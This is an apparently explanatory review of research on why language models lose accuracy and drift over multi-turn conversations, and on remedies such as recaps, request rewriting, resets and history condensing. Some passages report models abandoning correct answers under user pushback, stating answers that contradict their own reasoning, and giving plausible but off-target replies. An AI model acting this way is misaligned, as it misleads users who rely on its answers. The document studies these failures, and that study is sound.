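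To rule out length as the cause, the group replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. None of the 96 retested cases still showed pollution. That result was close to guaranteed, though, because the judge was looking for material from earlier replies, which had been removed. The length comparison by Li and colleagues is more informative because it scored whether the final answer was right.

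On the sharded arithmetic problems, leaving out the model's replies recovered only part of the lost accuracy. This fits the modest average gain in the replay experiment. Something besides the old replies must also be lowering accuracy.

### Details lost in the middle

The model may not give equal weight to information from different turns of the conversation. Laban and colleagues saw this in the summary task, where the user provides new documents at each turn and the model cites the ones it uses. After two turns, 48% of citations went to documents from the first turn and 49% to documents from the second. After eight turns, 20% went to documents from the last turn, while those from the second and third turns received 8% each. Earlier work found that models also neglect the middle of single long messages.

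If this neglect were the whole problem, repeating the details at the end would solve it. Laban and colleagues tested repetition in two ways. In the *recap* condition, the user restates all the pieces in one last message after the usual conversation. In the *snowball* condition, the user repeats all the earlier pieces with each new one. The scores below are averages over the four right-or-wrong tasks.

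| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces one at a time (sharded) | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| All earlier pieces repeated at each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| All pieces restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All pieces in one message, no conversation before it (concatenated) | 84.4 | 90.9 |

Both kinds of repetition help. The final recap helps more, perhaps in part because it gives the model an extra attempt with all the details in hand, but it still leaves a large gap. In the last two rows, the model has every detail in a single message, so none is missing or buried in the middle. The main difference is that in the recap condition an old conversation comes first. With that conversation in the transcript, GPT-4o-mini scores 18 points lower and GPT-4o 14 points lower than in the concatenated condition, even though they get several attempts instead of one.

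So for these two models, gathering the scattered details recovers about half of the loss, and the old conversation accounts for the rest. This also helps explain why the average gain was small in Li and colleagues' replay experiment, which removed the old replies but left the details scattered. The recap gathers the details but keeps the old replies. A single message with no history gathers the details and removes the old replies, and it recovers nearly the whole loss.

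### Missing information, or information the model fails to use?

Liu and colleagues instead use a formula that separates working out what the user wants from carrying it out, and they argue that conversation damages only the first skill. The key quantity is the conditional entropy H(intent | transcript), which measures how uncertain the user's intent remains given the transcript. If it is high, even a much larger model could not tell which interpretation is right.

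This account describes the snowball problem well when the model has seen only one message. After five messages, the pieces fit only one question, and models that receive them in a single list do almost as well as on the original request. Missing information therefore cannot explain why a model still fails at the end of a sharded conversation. Liu and colleagues nearly concede this when they discuss memory, writing that the model "usually has access to the raw information" but fails to work out how to apply it. That is a failure to infer the intent, as their account requires, but the model could have avoided it. Better training can reduce such failures, as it did for the small Llama model in *Found in Conversation*.

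They also argue from statistics that a bigger model would not help. Replotting the original results, they report a relative loss of about 60% for every model, large or small. But 60% is the share of the score that models kept. In the results table by Laban and colleagues, the fifteen models retain 61% of their full score on average, a loss of 39%. The share also varies, from 50.5% for OLMo 2, a small open model, to 66.1% for Llama 4 Scout. Even a constant loss would not show that misread intent is the cause, because any weakness the models share could produce the same pattern.

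Part of Liu and colleagues' account still holds. They point out that the simulated user never objects to a wrong answer and just moves on to the next detail, which a model could take as approval. Real users would sometimes complain, which would help the model recover. Their argument also holds for requests that stay incomplete, as when the manager types only "add a breakdown by region" and never mentions the period. The assistant then has to ask, or know from past work what she usually means.

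### Rewriting the request

Liu and colleagues' remedy works better than their explanation. They place a second model, the *Mediator*, between the user and the assistant. It reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which is all the assistant sees. The Mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests, using five pairs for each kind of task.

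Average accuracy rose from 53.6% to 73.9% for GPT-4o-mini, from 48.5% to 72.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 60.8% to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. All three still scored well below their accuracy on complete requests. Two simpler methods helped GPT-4o-mini much less. Summarising the conversation raised its accuracy to 54.7%, and Mem0, which stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later, raised it to 56.5%.

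Liu and colleagues take the contrast as proof that models need to understand the user as well as remember the facts. Mem0's poor result is evidence against simple forgetting as the cause, but the Mediator also gathers the details into one message and removes the assistant's old replies. The recap and replay experiments showed that each of these changes can help without any theory of the user's habits. Rewriting helped most on software commands in all three models, raising scores by 40 to 46 points, and software commands also gained the most when Li and colleagues deleted the old replies.

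The rules support the same conclusion. Under one published example, the Mediator must collect the details that the user gave and ignore the AI's responses. Under others, it must put events in order and drop phrases like "by the way". None of these rules describes a particular person, and there was only one kind of simulated user, so there were no personal habits to learn. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the assistant the rewritten request and leaving its old replies in the transcript. If the score stayed high, the improvement would be due to the rewriting.

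### Resetting when the model becomes unsure

Rewriting at every turn means an extra call to a model each time. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, do it only when the model seems to be losing its way. Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If one option has nearly all the probability, the model is confident. If many options are about equally likely, it is not. The entropy at position *i* measures this spread:

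Hᵢ = − Σ P(v) log P(v)

The sum runs over all possible tokens v. The system averages Hᵢ over each reply and compares the result with the average for the previous reply. If the average has risen by more than a set threshold, the model rewrites everything the user has said as a single request, answers it in a fresh chat, and continues from there.

Khalid and colleagues report that this raised GPT-4o-mini's average score over five tasks from 44.3 to 71.8, and GPT-4o's from 51.4 to 75.6. The resets cannot account for all of these gains. GPT-4o reset about once in every 51 pieces, and a question had about six pieces, so there was one reset for every eight or nine questions. Even if each reset had turned a certain failure into a success, the average would have risen by only about 12 points, half the reported gain. GPT-4o-mini reset on roughly every fifth question, which could explain at most about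 21 points of its 27.5-point gain.

The rest of the difference probably comes from comparing scores from two separate experiments. Khalid and colleagues took the scores without resets from the original experiment rather than rerunning those conversations. They used their own samples of 50 or 100 questions for each task, and an older version of GPT-4o than Laban and colleagues had tested.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B are more convincing because the model reset about once per question, often enough to explain a large gain, and because they include comparisons with resets at other times. On software commands, resets triggered by a jump in entropy raised accuracy by 12.5 points, resets after every fifth piece by 8.5, and random resets by 4.5. On database queries, the entropy trigger raised accuracy by 40 points and the fixed schedule by 26, though the trigger caused more than twice as many resets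 as the schedule. So even badly timed resets helped, and good timing seems to add to the gain.

### Condensing the history

*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conversation going but shortens its record. After every four turns, a second model in the background condenses them into a single exchange, which replaces the originals. It follows worked examples of what to copy word for word, merge or leave out. A simple check skips this step when the user has written a lot and the assistant's replies keep returning to the same material, because a shorter version might lose something important.

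With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, accuracy rose from 81.1% to 86.8% on software commands, from 83.5% to 84.8% on arithmetic, from 74.7% to 77.3% on Python functions and from 76.9% to 79.4% on database queries. Across all ten sets of tasks, the change in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.118). The database result suggests how much of the change is chance, because most of those conversations were too short to condense and the average history shrank only from 105 tokens to 104. The reduction in history length is more certain, with the arithmetic history falling from 1,260 tokens to 354.

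The check skipped the caption and summary tasks entirely, and when Singh and colleagues switched it off, the caption score fell by half. An ordinary summary also did worse than their method, often because it left out instructions from the user. This may be why summarising helped GPT-4o-mini so little in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. Even a good summary of what both sides said can lack the complete list of user requests that the assistant needs.

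### Comparing the remedies

All figures in the table are for GPT-4o-mini, except those for condensing, which are averages over the four tasks above for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Remedy | Tested by | Request in pieces | With the remedy | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all pieces at each turn | Laban and colleagues | 50.4 | 61.8 | 86.8 |
| Recap at the end | Laban and colleagues | 50.4 | 66.5 | 86.8 |
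| Summarise the conversation | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 |
| Retrieve stored facts | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| Rewrite as one request | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| Reset when entropy jumps | Khalid and colleagues | 44.3 | 71.8 | 73.8 (as a list) |
| Condense every four turns | Singh and colleagues | 79.1 | 82.1 | not given |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. On the same four kinds of task, Llama 3.3 70B averaged about 55% in the original experiment and 79.1% in the one by Singh and colleagues before any condensing, which suggests that their set-up was much easier. Still, the larger gains come from methods that give the model one complete request without its old replies. The entropy figure only partly fits this pattern, for the reasons above.

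Developers can't easily time a recap, because there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last. But a manager who sees the third draft go wrong can restate everything she wants at that point, and she will probably do better still if she does this in a new chat, as Laban and colleagues recommend. If she does not want to write it all out again, they suggest that she ask the assistant to consolidate everything she has told it so far and paste the result into the new chat.

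They did not test that last step, and it may lose something. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4% when it received the exact pieces as a list and 73.9% when another model had gathered them from the conversation. These scores come from two experiments, but a gap would be expected if the rewriting sometimes drops a detail or lets in an assumption from an old reply. Reading the consolidated request before sending it is therefore worthwhile. The manager could do this in a few seconds and would easily spot "the quarter".

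A fresh chat also loses whatever the assistant got right. Khalid and colleagues note this limit of their resets, which preserve only what the user said. If the manager likes the second paragraph of the old draft, she has to copy it into the new request. For code, deleting the old replies did harm on average, so the new request should probably include the last working version too.

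## Do errors and drift keep growing as a conversation gets longer?

The sharded conversations above end after a handful of messages, but some chats run for fifty turns, and coding assistants can take thousands of steps on one project. A common argument is that runs this long will nearly always fail because small chances of error compound. Dongre and colleagues take almost the opposite view, that drift levels off. Each view fits only some kinds of error.

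### The compounding argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. At each step, the model has some chance *e* of making an error.
2. That chance is the same at every step, whatever happened before.
3. Nobody repairs an error, so a single one ruins the result.
4. So the chance of success after *n* steps is (1 − e)ⁿ.

If *e* is 2%, the chance of success is 82% after 10 steps and 36% after 50. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from similar assumptions, which they credit to a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and ask how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to *s*:

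H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

With a 2% error rate per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 34 steps. With a 1% error rate, it takes about 69. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage, so small improvements in accuracy are valuable for long tasks.

The result depends heavily on the premise that nobody repairs anything. Suppose instead that as long as the work contains an error, there is a chance *r* at each turn that the user or the model fixes it. The chance that the work is sound after *n* turns is then

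r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the chance of success levels off at r/(r + e). In the table, *e* is always 2%.

| | After 10 turns | After 50 turns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 82% | 36% | 0% |
| Half of all errors caught at once, the rest never | 90% | 61% | 0% |
| Each turn has a 10% chance of repairing the work | 88% | 83% | 83% |

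Catching half the errors immediately only delays the decline, because the other half are never fixed. A modest chance of fixing old errors stops the decline.

In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the premise that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. People often apply the argument to single tokens, which would mean that almost any long reply goes wrong. But in the measurements the paper cites, only about 5 to 10% of tokens depend on distant parts of the text, and the rest become easier to predict as the text gets longer. In the board summary, the assistant is more likely to make a mistake when choosing the reporting period than when finishing the word "quarter".

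### What success rates on long tasks can show

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that an AI agent's risk of failure declines during a task. He had previously argued, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), that the risk was roughly constant, as it is for the decay of radioactive atoms, so success rates would fall exponentially with task length. This fitted data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, on how often agents complete software tasks that take people anything from seconds to hours. Ord changed his mind after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton added a parameter, *k*, that is below 1 if the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's estimate of *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

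*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a falling average risk of failure cannot show whether the risk within each task falls, stays constant or rises, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 20% risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average risk for the next step is only about 3%, though no task has become safer.

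Zhao then directly tested two open reasoning models, comparing their accuracy on the same first steps in a short task and in one twice as long. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those steps when the task was longer.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that failures have to come from its length. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Among models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning, nearly all got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

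One wrong addition makes every later total wrong, even if the model makes no further mistake. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each addition separately, treating the model's previous total as correct. This score fell over the turns too, so the model became more likely to make a new error.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and controlled how many were wrong. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 almost overcame the effect of length, but they still did worse with more errors in the history. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*. They think it happens because models learn to produce the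 most likely continuation of a text, which after many wrong sums is another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning increases the expected number of mistakes without changing the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first error. At a constant 2% error rate, the chance of 50 flawless turns is 36% and the expected number of mistakes is 1. If the rate rises to 10% after the first mistake, the chance of a flawless run is still 36%, but the expected number of mistakes is about 2.5.

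Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 was the same whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Asking models to check their previous total at each turn worked less well, because they made mistakes while checking and used up their context window sooner.

Reasoning may not stop earlier mistakes from lowering accuracy on harder problems. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was allowed limited reasoning. In the transcripts, a user had asked the same question several times and the assistant had given the same wrong answer each time. When the user asked again, accuracy on spatial problems was 37% lower on average than with no history, and all three models did worse. For small open models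 on multiple-choice questions, one planted mistake lowered accuracy by 10 to 42%, and five lowered it by 24 to 62%.

The small models were mostly copying the planted wrong answer. The hard science questions each had three wrong options and the planted one was picked at random, so a third of the models' wrong answers would match it by chance. With ten repetitions, 75 to 99% matched. However, few real users ask a question six times without comment, and a transcript like that makes the answer look settled.

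Evidence from more natural conversations is harder to interpret. In dialogues based on real patients' questions, *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 went wrong in 38.6% of the turns that followed a wrong answer and 6.3% of those that followed a right one, with a gap in the same direction for all five models. Some of this may be self-conditioning, but as with the logs of real chats, the same pattern would appear if some conversations were simply harder than others.

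### Damage that comes early

When an assistant keeps editing the same piece of work, errors build up, though not at a steady pace. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tests six models over eight turns of changes to a program. By the end, 40 to 73% of the tasks had lost some working behaviour. The biggest losses often came at the second or third turn, and mainly when the user asked for error handling or support for a wider range of inputs. The kind of change seems to matter more than the number of turns before it.

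The same early rise appears in *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), where 18 models answered questions about videos while the user supplied clues one at a time. In seven-turn dialogues, the share of answers that contradicted a clue rose from 14.2% at the first turn to 26.1% at the second, but was only 29.5% at the seventh. Each turn added another clue that an answer could contradict, so an easier task does not explain the levelling off.

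In *ChartEditBench* (2026), quality fell at every turn over five rounds of edits to a chart. Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped from 2.46 to 1.97, and the very small InternVL3-1B's dropped from 1.62 to 1.09. *ChartEditBench* concludes that errors compound more in weaker models. However, the two models lost almost the same number of points (0.49 and 0.53), and their percentage losses (20% and 33%) differ mainly because the small model started lower.

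### Drift that levels off

Dongre and colleagues, who measure drift as a model's distance from GPT-4.1, treat it as a quantity that can fall as well as rise. With *q* for the model's next-word probabilities and *p* for GPT-4.1's, the distance at each turn *t* is:

D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

D is zero if the two models agree exactly. They then describe how it changes from one turn to the next:

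Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder of the goal. To estimate the tendency, they fit a straight line to the observed changes:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ

The expected change in D is zero when D equals −a/b, the *equilibrium*. If *b* is negative, D tends to fall at the next turn when it is above the equilibrium and rise when it is below.

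They applied this to their eight-turn test of the formal academic tone. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which puts the equilibrium at 20.4. With reminders of the original instructions at turns 3 and 6, the estimated equilibrium fell to 17.6 for this model but rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7, for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

These estimates are weaker than they look, partly because eight turns give only seven changes to fit a line to. A negative *b* can also arise without any force pulling the model back. If D varied at random around a fixed average *m*, its next value would be *m* on average whatever its current value, so the line would have a = m and b = −1. Most of the fitted slopes are close to −1. The estimate of 17.6 comes from a line with a slope of −2.44. Under that equation, each deviation from 17.6 would lead to one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction,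 so D would swing more and more widely and never settle at 17.6. The drop from 20.4 to 17.6 is therefore poor evidence that reminders work.

A second experiment supports them better. Three open models (the two Llamas and Qwen 2 7B) played customers of a shop or an airline in conversations of about ten turns, and D stayed within a narrow range throughout. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered average D by 6 to 12% and raised another model's ratings of how well the customers stayed on goal by about 0.5 to 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

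So drift doesn't have to keep growing, at least over ten turns. But these models were playing users, not assistants, and they are small or old by current standards. A model can also stay a steady distance from GPT-4.1 while doing badly throughout. Without reminders, all three models averaged below 3 out of 5.

### More turns or more text?

A longer conversation usually has both more turns and more text, and the added text alone can make a model perform worse. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites 2025 work by Du and others in which models did worse on longer inputs, even when the extra length was only blank space. In Zhao's experiments, longer lists in the prompt were the largest cause of the lost accuracy. For one of the two models, the lists added only 144 tokens, about a paragraph.

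The number of turns has a less consistent effect. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many small turns, while Gemma 3 12B did best with either very many or very few. When a model could see only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. That works for a running total, because the last total is all the model needs, but it would be risky if the user had given an important rule at the start.

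In a customer service conversation, the assistant may need an order number that the customer gave dozens of turns earlier. *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) attributes 23.5% of failures in 8-turn dialogues and 35.9% in 32-turn dialogues to missing an earlier detail of this kind. The increase suggests that forgetting matters more in longer conversations, but the figures are shares of all failures, so they don't show how much more often the model failed.

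For the sales manager, then, pasting a long table into the chat could do as much harm as several more turns.

### Instructions and character

Developers usually give an assistant standing instructions about its role and manner before the user's first message. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Kenneth Li and others found in 2024 that models departed noticeably from such instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The researchers suspected that the instructions lose influence as they become a smaller part of the text.

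If that were the whole explanation, the drift would keep growing. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 57 real sessions with coding assistants, the longest with 2,484 user messages. At various points, the researchers copied the transcript, asked the model an unrelated question, such as its favourite programming language, and discarded the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of equal length. A model would typically say that it has no preferences after filler, but might answer "Python" after a real session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner.

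In the main test, with Claude Sonnet 5, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction, which shortens the transcript, made almost no difference. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. But for format instructions, a similar exchange that didn't mention character worked equally well, so the reminder may simply prompt the model to follow instructions.

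The size of the shift is uncertain. It averaged 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but when Ding and colleagues used five different models as judges, the scores differed even on its direction. In tests of newer models from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. It is also debatable whether naming a favourite language is a fault. Breaking an output format rule is more clearly a fault. Some older Claude models did this after a long session, while newer models mostly complied.

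The topic of a conversation may matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that separates its usual assistant character from other characters. Over conversations of up to 15 turns, three open models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (it explained 53 to 77% of the variation) but poorly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The drift looks more like a response to the user's latest message than a gradual build-up, although that message itself depends on the conversation so far.

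### When the user insists on a mistake

A user who keeps repeating a false claim can also lead a model into error. *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, September 2026) describes a *Scientific Reports* study of seven models, all of which are now old. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm repeated falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting a false statement, so the answer a user got depended on when they stopped. Four of the models corrected their errors every time they had a second chance.

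An AI system that changes its answer under pressure may be correcting a mistake. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), researchers challenged four AI systems three times on each of 237 answers. Gemini 2.0 Pro changed 43 right answers to wrong ones and 10 wrong answers to right ones. Its final score implies that it started with 205 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so it gave up 21% of the right answers and fixed 31% of the wrong ones. The challenges still lowered its score because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones.

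*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) shows that a single rate of changed answers can hide large differences in how models respond to pushback. The study ran about 760,000 controlled replays with eleven frontier models. Some models held firm when the user questioned an answer but gave way when the user asserted the opposite, and others did the reverse, so a model's rank under one kind of pressure was almost unrelated to its rank under the other. One model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

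A model can give in to pushback even when its reasoning stays correct. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested reasoning models with eight turns of pushback. In the most common failure among the strong reasoners, the written reasoning still reached the correct option but the model then stated a wrong one, so more reasoning will not fix this failure.

It is less clear whether the effect of pressure keeps growing, because most tests are short. *FIGS* (2026) describes one widely used test, SYCON-Bench, which stops after five rounds and in which the user never gives the model a good reason to change its position. *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to 25 turns and tailors each challenge to the model's last reply, which is closer to how a stubborn person argues.

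### Which errors grow, and which get repaired

Errors keep growing when later work builds on them and nobody checks, as with a running total or a program that loses one function after another. Changes in the assistant's manner and contradictions of earlier details mostly appear within the first few turns and then level off, at least over the lengths tested so far. The assistant may become more or less likely to give way to the user as the conversation goes on, depending on the model and how the user argues.

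Models usually need outside feedback to correct their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without such feedback, and sometimes make it worse. They do better when the task provides feedback. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's researchers read failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model. They found that the newer model was much better at adapting to mistakes, while GPT-4 often repeated the failed action. Agents still struggled when the task gave no clear feedback.

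Hiding an error from an AI model can keep the model from repairing it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly menu, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When a note named the mistake and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no information. When the researchers instead edited the transcript to show the agent entering the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the new model got 44% right, compared with 50% with the unedited transcript.

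Deleting old replies helped in the replay experiments, where the mistakes existed only in the conversation. But if an assistant has saved the wrong sales figure to the company's records, opening a new chat will not remove it, so the manager should tell the assistant about the figure in the new chat.

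## What goes wrong, and gets repaired, in real conversations

Unlike the simulated users in most of the experiments above, real users can object, rephrase the request or leave. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, looked for these reactions in 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The Stanford University researchers wrote questions for a language model to answer about each conversation, and Anthropic's analysis tool Clio sorted the answers into groups. The researchers received only totals and a description of each group, not the conversations themselves.

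### Friction in half of the conversations

Shao and colleagues use the word *friction* for anything that slows users down on the way to their goal. The labelling model marked 49.7% of conversations as having friction. It attributed 38.6% of these cases to the assistant, mostly because it lacked an ability the task required (28.5% of all friction cases) or made something up (8.3%). It attributed 19.4% to the user, nearly always because the request left something out. In the other 42.0%, the largest group, the user's request was vague and the assistant misread it. Vague or incomplete requests therefore contributed to about 61% of friction cases, or 30% of all conversations.

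One of the study's examples comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that the researchers used to develop their questions. A user asked for a comic video script in which "the NK" answers the web's most asked questions, and the assistant wrote a long script about North Korea. The user replied that NK meant the Night King, a villain in *Game of Thrones*, and got a new script about him. The user repaired the misunderstanding in one turn. Asking what NK meant would also have taken one turn, but it would have spared the user a long script about the wrong subject.

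The labelling model behind the 49.7% figure was told to count misunderstandings, wrong outputs, unmet expectations and "clarification loops". If the assistant had asked about NK and the user had answered, it might have counted that exchange as friction too. An assistant that asked more questions could then show more friction while making fewer mistakes, so the figure is a poor measure of whether asking helps.

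The labels are also less certain than the sample size suggests. For each question, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations, and the two agreed 56% of the time at first. The researchers then reworded the questions until the model got all ten right. Because they reused the same conversations, the perfect score is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on others. They could not check any labels against the Claude conversations. The sample also leaves out Claude Code and other products in which Claude works on longer tasks by itself.

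### How users repair a misunderstanding

In 78.7% of the conversations with friction, users tried to fix the problem. About half (49.7%) made a direct repair, for example by correcting the assistant or supplying what was missing, and 22.3% reworded their request. Others asked questions to check that they and the assistant understood each other, which the study calls *disambiguating*. The friction was productive in 67.1% of the cases where users disambiguated and 61.8% of those where they made a repair. It was productive in 81.5% of cases where users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error. Rewording was productive less often, perhaps because it doesn't help when the assistant is unable to do the task.

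These percentages do not show how well each method would work for a given user. People who challenge the model's reasoning have usually noticed a flaw in it, so they may know the subject better than people who only rephrase. The outcome measure also favours some methods, because friction counted as productive if it led to clarification or deeper understanding. A clear answer to a user's question meets that standard almost automatically, even if the finished work is no better.

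Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, matching them by the kind of work, its estimated market value, the subject, the month and whether the user had a software job. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of those by users rated as novices ended in a verified success (with evidence such as passing tests), compared with 15% for users rated as experts. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Knowing the subject probably helps people steer the assistant back. But a model rated expertise partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so repairing a session well would itself have made a user look more expert.

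In the Stanford study, users started over in 0.8% of conversations with friction, but the study counted only restarts within the same chat. It would have missed users who opened a new chat, the remedy that did well in the experiments above. Shaikh and colleagues followed individual WildChat users from one chat to the next. Among users with more than one session, 10.7% of sessions began by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour. That is a share of all sessions, not just those with friction, so restarting is probably much more common than 0.8% suggests.

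### Who asks for clarification

Shaikh and colleagues also found that, in logs from WildChat and Bing Chat, users sought or gave clarification in 6% of their turns and assistants in 2%. They conclude that models are a third as likely as people to initiate clarification. However, the people in this comparison are users, who have a different role from assistants and may have more to ask about after receiving a long answer.

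MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which crowd workers played both user and assistant, offers a closer comparison. Its human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns, so there is no evidence here that models ask less often than a person would in the same role. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with AI assistants, compared with 3% with human ones. The human assistants may have asked at better moments, or their tasks may have left less to clarify.

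AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. When it is unclear what the user wants, a model can cover several possibilities in one long answer instead of asking a question, but this gives the user more to read.

The clarification figures are small enough for labelling errors to matter. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels. Three of the researchers labelled 30 conversations by hand to check it, and much of their early disagreement was over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. The assistants in these logs are also several generations old.

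In more recent logs from Claude Code, by contrast, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

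### Longer conversations and harder work

In the Stanford data, conversations averaged 6.5 turns when the task was private and easy to undo, such as brainstorming a story, and 12.4 turns when it was high-stakes, such as a legal filing. Shao and colleagues also link higher stakes to more friction. Since higher stakes go with both longer conversations and more friction, length itself may not be what causes the trouble.

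The nature of the work can explain both the length of a conversation and the friction in it. A legal filing has more details to get right than a story idea, so it takes more turns and offers more chances to misunderstand. People also take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. The share of users who took Claude's output without changing it fell from 21% for the least serious tasks to 13% for the most serious. Difficulty and stakes are *confounders*, which means they affect both length and friction and can make the two rise together even if neither causes the other.

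Friction also makes conversations longer, since every repair takes at least one more message. And a longer conversation is more likely to contain some friction even if the risk per turn stays constant. For example, if each turn has a 10% chance of friction, 47% of six-turn conversations will contain some, compared with 72% of twelve-turn conversations.

Researchers can try to remove the effect of difficulty with statistics. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, had a language model rate about 21,000 WildChat conversations for the complexity of the task and the user's skill with AI. The most skilled users had signs of failure in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least skilled. But they also brought much harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5. Once the analysis held complexity and length constant, the relationship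 reversed, and skill predicted slightly more success.

In the same analysis, each additional turn still lowered the odds of success by about 21% with complexity and skill held constant. But a conversation counted as a success only if it contained no sign of failure anywhere. The NK conversation would probably count as a failure, although the user ended up with the right script. By this measure, longer conversations would look worse even if users repaired every error, for the same reason as in the 10% example. Testing whether length itself does harm requires giving the same task in conversations of different lengths and scoring the final result, as the experiments in earlier sections did.

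### Failures that nobody mentions

Logs are also biased towards failures that users point out. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. By its labels, 63% of the conversations contained a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no clear sign of it. One common type is the *silent mismatch*, in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's but gives an answer plausible enough that the user doesn't object. If the sales manager had sent the quarterly summary to the board without noticing that it covered the wrong period, a count of complaints would have missed the failure.

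When the researchers left out conversations with only one user message, the share of unmentioned failures fell from 79% to 50%. Users can complain about a reply only by sending another message. This is another reason for longer conversations to look worse in the logs, since users point out some errors in them that would have gone unmentioned in shorter ones.

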